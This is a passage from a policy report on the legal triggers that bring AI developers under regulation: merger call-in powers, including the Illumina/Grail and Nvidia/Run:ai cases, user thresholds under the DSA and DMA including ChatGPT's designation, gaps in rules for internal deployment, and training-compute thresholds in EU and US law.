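Most buyers therefore only have to fill in a form and wait some weeks. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that only one of the nine final orders blocked a deal outright, and suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. A one-year fall in such a small total is weak evidence, since a few unusual deals can change it, and the number of call-ins rose slightly. Defence accounts for 58% of notifications.

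Of the 60 deals called in, 54 came from notifications, and officials found the other six by monitoring the market. Nobody knows how many relevant deals they missed. Wollmann's study of American mergers suggests that authorities seldom investigate deals that nobody notifies, so the British power probably works best in sectors where buyers must also notify deals.

That duty may soon cover fewer AI companies. The Cabinet Office issued a written statement in March 2026 on the regulations that list the sensitive sectors. In July, Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reported that the proposed reforms would narrow compulsory notification for AI and widen it for data centres. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) still described reforms to the regime as expected in August. A narrower definition of the AI sector would not change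 the call-in power, but the government would have to find more of the relevant deals on its own.

### Article 22 and the Illumina judgment

The European Commission has no call-in power of its own. Oppenhoff's *Focus on Antitrust Law* (2026) notes that creating one would mean amending the EU Merger Regulation, which requires unanimity among the member states. The Commission has instead relied on Article 22 of that regulation, which lets a member state ask it to review a deal below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the requesting state.

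The article's drafters mainly had in mind countries without merger control of their own. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging every member state to refer deals, including those below the state's own thresholds. It soon had a test case in Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA and had agreed to buy Grail, a developer of cancer screening tests, for $8 billion. Grail had no revenue, so neither the EU nor the French thresholds covered the deal, as Mondaq's *The EU Court of Justice's judgment in Illumina/Grail* explains. France referred it anyway, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request, according to the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

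The Commission accepted the case in April 2021 and prohibited the deal in September 2022, because it expected the purchase to stifle innovation in cancer tests based on DNA sequencing. Other developers of such tests depended on Illumina's machines. The concern would be similar if a cloud company bought one of the AI laboratories that rent its chips. Illumina had already completed the purchase and had to undo it. The company spun off Grail as a separate listed company in June 2024 and lost billions of dollars on its investment, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024).

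In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission should never have taken the case. The Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that cannot review the deal under its own law (*Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). The ruling also ended the attempt to refer Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

Countries without merger control can still use Article 22 to refer deals, as its drafters intended. According to the European Commission, the EU's General Court confirmed this after Luxembourg referred the purchase of Boissons Heintz by Brasserie Nationale, a drinks company. This exception is unlikely to help with AI deals. Weil's *Catch me if you can part II* reports that Luxembourg has shown no willingness to refer deals without a clear local connection and plans to introduce its own merger control. Every other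 member state needs a power in national law, such as a call-in power, before it can refer a deal.

### Call-in powers in EU countries

The countries with call-in powers include Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden. Twelve more are considering such powers, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*, and the French authority is pressing for them. Andreas Mundt has said he is open to the idea in Germany, which still relies on its price test.

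Oppenhoff explains that an authority using these powers generally has to expect significant harm to competition and must act within a set time after the deal closes, such as six months in Italy or 12 in Lithuania. Lithuania sets no turnover condition. Italy does, but a large buyer can meet it alone if combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion, so the target needs no revenue.

A call-in power can also let a country spare ordinary companies from merger review. Ireland's thresholds were so low that it reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, many of them harmless. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said that higher thresholds from July 2026 would remove about half of these. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, quotes Gray calling the combination of higher thresholds and a call-in power "pro-business". That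 description is reasonable, because exempting more deals is less risky if the authority can still examine the occasional harmful one.

Authorities can also challenge some completed takeovers under the rules against abuse of market power. The EU's highest court allowed this in its 2023 Towercast judgment. In November 2025 the French authority became the first to use this power to fine a company, the medical booking service Doctolib, for buying its rival MonDocteur. Oppenhoff calls the fine largely symbolic. The rules apply only to buyers that already dominate a market, so they could affect Nvidia more easily than a company that is new to AI.

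### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

Nvidia agreed in April 2024 to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides the capacity of AI chips among tasks and users. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal met neither the EU nor the Italian turnover thresholds, according to the Commission's account in EU Reporter.

The Italian authority used its call-in power to require a notification and then asked the Commission to take over the case under Article 22. The Commission agreed on 31 October 2024, eight weeks after the Illumina judgment. Weil's *Catch me if you can* points out that this was the first referral the Commission had accepted since that ruling. The Commission examined whether Nvidia could use its strength in AI chips to put competing software at a disadvantage. It found that customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai and cleared the deal without conditions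 in December 2024. Nvidia completed the purchase that month, about eight months after announcing it.

Nvidia nevertheless sued the Commission on 10 January 2025. It asked the General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral, arguing that it broke the Illumina rule, according to the official notice in EUR-Lex. Reuters' report *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court* quotes Nvidia describing Italy's powers as "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary". Winning would not change the outcome for Run:ai, but it would make it harder for the Commission to review Nvidia's future purchases.

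The Commission and Nvidia disagree about what it means for a national authority to have jurisdiction. The Commission can point out that Italian law allowed the Italian authority to review the deal, whereas French law gave France no power over the Grail deal. Nvidia replies that a power based on an official's assessment of risk cannot replace a threshold. At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*).

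The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). Its failure to do so weakens its case, because it is harder to argue that Italy lacked jurisdiction while leaving the Italian decision unchallenged. The trade group Chamber of Progress supports Nvidia in court, while Italy, France, Spain and six other European countries support the Commission (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*).

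The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026. If Nvidia wins, countries could probably keep their call-in powers but could no longer pass the deals to the Commission. Gray warned that several national authorities would then have to review the same deal at different times, which would be worse for companies than a single review in Brussels.

The Run:ai case is good evidence that a call-in power can reach an AI company with almost no sales. It is weaker evidence that such reviews are useful, since the Commission found no problem. Run:ai made tools for running AI workloads, so the case is also a poor guide to how an authority would assess the purchase of a frontier developer.

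### Legal certainty

The Illumina judgment lends support to Nvidia's complaint about discretion, because the court stressed that companies need to be able to tell whether they must notify a deal. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* argues that Italy's power satisfies the judgment's demand for national jurisdiction but arguably not this concern, because a company cannot find out "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in its deal. Companies can apply a turnover threshold just by checking their accounts. To judge whether an authority might want to look at a deal, however, they must analyse in depth what it would do to competition, as Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* (2025) notes.

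Supporters usually reply that published criteria and deadlines limit the uncertainty. The UK government must publish a statement of how it expects to use its power, and the current one focuses on what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer gains. In June 2026 the European Competition Network (2026), which joins the Commission and the national authorities, issued a joint statement in favour of call-in powers. It recommended that authorities use them case by case and, in principle, only within a period fixed in advance, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *European Competition Network issues joint statement on merger call-in mechanisms* (2026). Countries could add further criteria, such as a likely effect on local competition.

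Deadlines are the more convincing part of this reply. A company can't easily tell whether its deal meets criteria such as a "concrete risk to competition", because deciding whether the risk exists is much of the review's purpose. With a deadline, the parties at least know when they can stop worrying. Six months is still a long time for a startup that needs the buyer's money to pay for chips, and the UK's general limit of five years is far longer. A British buyer can shorten the wait by notifying voluntarily, as 147 did in 2025–26.

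The powers have also affected few companies so far. Gray said that, apart from Italy, nearly every EU country with a call-in power had used it only once. The average company therefore has little to fear, but a large technology company buying an AI developer is far more likely to attract regulators' attention. Such a buyer can usually afford the legal advice. It also faces uncertainty under the German price test, despite that test's fixed figures.

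### Developers that never make a deal

Merger law and investment screening apply only when there is a deal, and no reform can change that. DeepSeek's money came from the hedge fund that owns it, so it could train its models without any new investor gaining control. A developer can also raise billions from many investors without any of them gaining material influence. Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence would have bought about 14% to 16% of the company at the $32 billion valuation reported at the time. That is below the British 25% level, although a stake that size could contribute to material influence. The Act probably did not apply anyway, because Safe Superintelligence has its offices in California and Israel.

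Timing also limits call-in powers, because an investor may take its stake years before the developer trains a dangerous model, and training the model is not an acquisition. Once the UK government has cleared a deal, it can reopen the case only if someone gave it false or misleading information. If it cleared the deal when the developer was a small research team, the clearance still stands after that team trains a model with 10^26 operations.

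When a deal leads to a review, the authority examines the change of ownership or its effect on competition. British officials can demand information about the target, possibly including test results for its models, and a final order could bar an investor from accessing a model's weights. But the order's conditions must address a risk that the acquisition creates. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon no matter who owned the company, the Act would give the government no general power to require safety tests. The government would need powers over AI models themselves to require such tests, which a later section discusses.

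The example developer has no activities or customers in the UK, so it is outside the Act, and ministers could not call in the cloud company's $2 billion investment however worried they were about the model. As with the CMA's hybrid test, a small research office in London would change this. If the stake was above 25% and the office's work fell within the AI definition, the cloud company would have to notify the government of the investment. Ministers could still call in a smaller stake if it gave the cloud company material influence. They would then consider whether this particular investor endangered national security, and might well clear the investment. If ten unconnected investors had each put in $200 million for a few percent of the shares and no special rights, the London office would make no difference, because none of them would have gained control.

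## User numbers, and duties that begin at release

A developer that never sells a controlling stake stays outside merger control and investment screening, but it may still come under laws that apply once enough people use its product. Many AI products are free, so they can gain users long before they earn revenue. The search feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT passed the EU's main user threshold in 2025, although the strictest duties for large services will not apply to it until January 2027. A model that its developer does not release never passes such a threshold. Several AI laws also leave unreleased models largely uncovered, because most of their duties begin only at release.

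### What each law counts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal and harmful content online. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", companies that control how other businesses reach their customers. California's AI Transparency Act helps people recognise AI-generated media. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct.

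| Law | Size test | Other conditions | Can a company without revenue meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, strictest tier | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The service is an online platform or a search engine | Yes |
| DMA | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year | A listed service in at least three member states, with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years | Yes, through its market value |
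| California's AI Transparency Act | More than one million monthly visitors or users | A generative AI system that people in California can use | Yes |
| UK strategic market status | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK | No |

The DSA threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. Companies count their own users and publish a six-month average at least twice a year. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) tells them to count a person who uses several devices only once, and lets them leave out bots. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see indexed results. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter, without any web search, is not counted under this definition.

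The choice of what to count can decide whether a service meets the threshold. The European Commission's list of very large services includes the clothing retailer Zalando, and gives its reported monthly users as 74.5 million for its retail business but only 26.8 million for content from other sellers. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that shows its own content and other sellers' content on the same interface must count every visitor.

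A chatbot does not fit either of the DSA's categories neatly. An online platform stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, as a social network does, whereas a chatbot usually generates an answer for one person. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. That describes a chatbot with web access fairly well, but a chatbot without it could have 200 million European users and still fit neither category.

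The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, web browsers and virtual assistants, but not chatbots. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls physical devices. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports that some commentators think chatbots fall outside this definition because they mainly generate answers themselves. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that books hotels or orders groceries through other companies. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a company whose only product is AI cannot become a gatekeeper unless its product fits a listed category.

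The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) considered the list and found that the DMA did not need revising. The Commission therefore did not add generative AI, as Tech Policy Press reported. None of the 23 services the Commission had designated by then was a chatbot, but a chatbot may still qualify as a search engine. In July 2026 the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions could get access to Google's search data if they met the DMA's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal.

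The DMA's value test is unusual because a company can meet it through investors' expectations instead of sales. Safe Superintelligence would not meet the DMA's numerical tests, because its reported valuation of $32 billion is less than half the value threshold and it has no users. The Commission can still designate a company that falls short of these tests, but it must first investigate and show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and users, and has a lasting position or can be expected to gain one soon.

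California's threshold is far lower, and a chatbot clearly counts as a generative AI system, but the duties are narrow. A provider must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio its system generates, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects such content. The Act does not cover text, so the provider of a text-only chatbot would have almost no duties. A 2025 amendment delayed the start of these duties from January to August 2026.

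The British regime has no list of services, so the CMA could designate a company for its chatbot. User numbers can help show market power, but the turnover test still excludes a popular service that earns little. If a tenth of the $12.7 billion that OpenAI projected for 2025 came from the UK, its British turnover would have been almost exactly £1 billion. When the CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025, it included the AI-written answers in Google Search but not the separate Gemini assistant.

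### How ChatGPT became a search engine in EU law

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest user figure for ChatGPT's search feature. The earlier figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* and Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

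| Figure | Average monthly users in the EU | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As of October 2024 | 11.2 million | a quarter |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | just below |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| Published in April 2026 | about 159 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

Averaging over six months caused some delay. The reported average almost quadrupled between the first two reports, so ChatGPT search had very probably passed 45 million monthly users by March 2025, even though the average had not. A fast-growing company's annual revenue lags behind its current sales for the same reason.

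Classifying ChatGPT took longer. OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on 22 October 2025, but the Commission did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May (2026) explain that people had disagreed about whether a generative AI assistant could be a search engine, because the DSA predates the technology's widespread use. While the Commission was assessing OpenAI's figures, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

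ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine in December 2026, but the additional duties have not yet started. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections or public security, hire independent auditors, and give approved researchers access to data. By then, about 15 months will have passed since it first published a user figure above the threshold, and nearly four years since it released GPT-4.

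Commentators still disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers only information retrieval, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the decision does not separate the two. They add that even if it does, the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission had not published the decision by early November, so neither reading is certain. Stan's reading would exclude much of what people do with ChatGPT.

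The DMA would take even longer to apply if the Commission relied on its numerical tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, so the first full year in which it could have met the user thresholds is 2025, and it could not complete the required three years until the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner by investigating. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", though the test for it would be more demanding than the one ChatGPT has just passed.

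The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA because of its reach, not its capability. Announcing the designation, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen referred to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". Wikipedia, with 151.1 million monthly users, is in the same tier. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with a much weaker one and kept its users, the designation would still apply.

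### Harm that grows with reach

For many kinds of harm, the number of users is the right thing to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously bad medical advice to one in every million users each month. With 185 million users, about 185 people a month would receive it, compared with an average of about one every ten months with 100,000 users. A small bias in how a chatbot selects news sources could affect an election if half the voters used it, but would hardly matter if a few thousand people did.

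User counts also cover free services that a revenue trigger would miss. The DSA applies in full to the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and sells nothing to most of its readers. For the same reason, a user trigger works better than a revenue trigger for an AI company that gives away a popular chatbot. However, the DSA caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a service with many users and almost no revenue would risk only a small fine.

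The argument for a user trigger does not extend to weapons misuse, theft of a model's weights or loss of control, which need only one outside user or none. Even where the number of users matters, a developer may not know it. When other companies build the model into their products, people use it through those companies' websites. When a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab have done, people can run copies on their computers, and no one counts them. A user trigger works best for a company that runs its own popular website or app.

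### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act has no user threshold for developers of general-purpose models. Its rules for them generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use. This includes supplying it for free, so a company with no revenue can be subject to the rules as soon as it publishes a model. The rules may not apply to a model that the company never supplies to anyone.

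Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill treat internal deployment. They point out that the models companies use internally are often "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Such a model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which customers could not do through a chatbot.

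The EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, the complete products built around models, apply when a company puts a system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The rules on general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, partly connects the two by saying that a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would reach most models that do real work inside a company, because the company must first connect them to its tools and data.

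The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and influential ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties itself, so it is a weaker basis than an article would be.

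The Act also exempts research and testing before release or use (Article 2(8)) and systems that serve only scientific research (Article 2(6)). Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a model that helps a company build its next commercial model. Their reading is sensible, but no court has ruled on it.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. Developers also set their own risk levels (Measure 4.1) and largely decide for themselves whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

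SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish their report on a model until they release it. Large frontier developers must still cover internal use in their safety frameworks and review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on it.

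The quarterly summaries these developers send to the state can also miss gradual changes. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough for the company to report under its own criteria. The state receives only summaries, not test results, and cannot independently check them. New York requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies use internally.

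Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Section 4(a) would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Section 4(b) would prohibit them from deploying a model without complying, but the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the prohibition would not apply to a model that never leaves the company. The department could still ask for information, but only from a company it already knew about.

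Later changes in state law address few of these criticisms. Kwon and Casper already include the registration duty and quarterly summaries from the March 2026 text in their account of RAISE. The independent audits in the Illinois bill could help more by checking a company's claims about internal use.

The revenue test exempts a company such as Safe Superintelligence from the state duties on internal use, however "extensively" is interpreted. The EU's rules for models have no comparable revenue test, so they could apply to a low-revenue developer that works in the EU.

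Kwon and Casper compare legal texts, so their paper is good evidence of what companies may lawfully keep to themselves, but not of how often internal use causes harm. Their evidence for the scale of that use is largely executives' statements, such as Dario Amodei's remark that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. They also recognise that broad duties could burden ordinary research and expose trade secrets. They discuss instead basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company depends on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure, or starting duties once a company's total computing power used to run a model passes a limit. Officials could check computing power more easily, though a company can use a great deal of it for harmless tasks.

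### The example developer before and after a release

The example developer has no outside users, so it meets neither the DSA nor the California user threshold, and its turnover is too low for the British test. An investor paid $2 billion for a minority stake, which implies that the developer is worth more than $4 billion. Its value would have to be many times that to reach the DMA's €75 billion threshold, and it would still need users.

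If all the developer's internal use of its model takes place outside the EU, the AI Act's rules for models do not apply. If the developer opened a laboratory in Paris and researchers there used the model in their daily work, Recital 97 might bring the model under those rules, because its training compute is 20 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer's few duties in California would stay the same.

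A developer with no revenue would take on new duties if it published its model's weights for anyone to download. California would require a release report, and the EU AI Act's duties would begin if the developer made the weights available in the EU as part of its business. The developer would still have no revenue, and it would have no user figures to report if people ran the model only on their own computers.

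## Training compute and training cost as triggers

Training a large model takes a great deal of computation, whether or not the developer offers the model to customers. A trigger based on training compute therefore applies equally to a developer with no revenue and one with billions. The EU AI Act and the US state laws both use such triggers, and some legislators have added a test based on the cost of the compute. The main doubt about compute triggers is whether the number of operations still indicates what a model can do.

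### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in a single number. Companies have to plan and reserve computing capacity in advance, so Recital 112 of the EU AI Act assumes that they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

More compute also tends to produce more capable models. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall at a regular rate as compute and data increase. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this let companies roughly forecast a model's performance before paying to train it. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist call the correlation between compute and capability strong "for a given type of AI model". Compute is much less useful for comparing models built with different methods, such as one from 2023 and one from 2026.

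Toner and Fist also expected a compute threshold to spare small developers automatically, because training a frontier model already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The investors at Andreessen Horowitz dispute this because some of the startups they describe spend that much with only a handful of staff.

### What the thresholds count

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that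 safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, as the section on capability tests explains.

The Commission's AI Office can now enforce these rules by requesting documents, running its own evaluations, ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the Act left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

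The US threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used it as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a more detailed definition. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research shows that models become especially dangerous at that level. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

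American investment rules use lower thresholds. The Treasury Department prohibits certain investments in Chinese developers of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notification of some investments above 10^23, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations to train, which puts it between the two thresholds.

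California's definition of training compute covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines define it in more detail but are not legally binding.

| Computation used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
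| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including discarded samples | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not specified |
| Testing the model | Need not count | Not specified |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Need not count | Not specified |
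| Training a larger model whose answers then train this one | Need not count | Not specified |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*). The guidelines also accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly estimates 8×10^24 operations may have used 1.04×10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

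### From chips to operations and dollars

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 H100 chips for 94 days. The Commission puts the chip's maximum speed at 989 trillion operations per second and uses a utilisation of 50% in its examples. Ninety-four days is about 8.12 million seconds, so:

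C = 25,000 × 8.12 million × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 10^26

The run takes 56.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $113 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same chips a little over nine days and cost about $11 million.

The H100 speed given in the first section is about four times as high because it is for less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a company that trains with less precise numbers can pass the threshold sooner and more cheaply.

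Utilisation also makes a large difference to the cost. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At full speed, these chips would have performed about 6×10^25 operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25, which implies a utilisation of about a third. At that rate, the 10^26 run in the example would take 140 days and cost about $170 million. None of these cost figures includes salaries, failed experiments or data.

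### Tests based on training cost

Under the $100 million test in the final version of SB 1047, developers would have calculated the cost of computation from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, not from what they actually paid. A discount from an investor therefore would not have taken a model out of the bill's scope. The bill would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

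The cost test would have made little difference at first, because a run of more than 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. It would have narrowed the law as computing became cheaper. At 50% utilisation, the run in the example costs more than $100 million only if the rent is above about $1.77 per chip-hour. At $1.50, it would cost $85 million and the law would not apply to an identical model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million threshold.

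New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, also combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. It added a rule for distillation, which SB 1047 lacked. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. As under SB 1047, developers were to calculate costs from published market prices, a method *RTFB the RAISE Act* praises as clear and generous to developers.

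At $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, $5 million buys about 4.5×10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. The distillation rule would therefore have covered much smaller models, but not many more companies. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would still not have been a "large developer", because the Act also required more than $100 million in total spending on computing, as the National Law Review reported. The March 2026 amendment dropped these tests.

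The investors' point about small teams is a reasonable objection to using training cost to measure company size. The objection matters less for a safety law, but legislators who want to spare small teams need to adjust the duties to what those teams can do.

Market prices only partly answer Appenzeller and Perault's objection about models that several companies build in stages. These prices show what each operation costs, but not which companies' operations to count.

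### Which models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI has searched for models above the EU threshold among recent releases, benchmark leaders and popular downloads. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 operations and 22 more that it could not rule out. It puts only two of the 33 above 10^26, but the list includes no models released after mid-2025. The table adds two models below the EU threshold and Grok 4, whose training run is the largest known according to Epoch AI's September 2026 overview.

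| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5×10^26 | yes | yes |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10^26 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | yes | probably |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | yes | probably not |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | yes | probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4×10^25 | yes | probably not |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | yes | no |
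| o3-mini | no figure; likely below 10^25 | probably not | no |
| DeepSeek V3 | about 3.3×10^24 (rule of thumb) | no | no |

Several of these models were among the best when they came out, and the US laws would not have covered most of them. Epoch AI had to infer some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the actual compute for Claude Opus 4 could be below 10^26, or that for GPT-4.5 above it.

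Outsiders know even less about newer models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly withhold the sizes of their models and datasets, which are two of the main inputs to an estimate. Developers know their own numbers, so they can still comply, but it is hard for anyone else to notice if one doesn't.

Forecasters expect the number of models above the thresholds to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by the start of 2030 (61 and 528). Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, the latter with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The two forecasts for 10^26 agree fairly well. If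 the number in Epoch AI's projection grows by the same percentage each year between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

The table lists three models above 10^26 operations, far fewer than 30, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because companies disclose so little. They may also have trained fewer very large models than Epoch AI expected. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in all. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

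The EU's compute threshold may already be too low for its purpose. The AI Act's stricter rules are meant for models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the field progresses, but the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 17 months.

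The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

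### Gaining capability without more training compute

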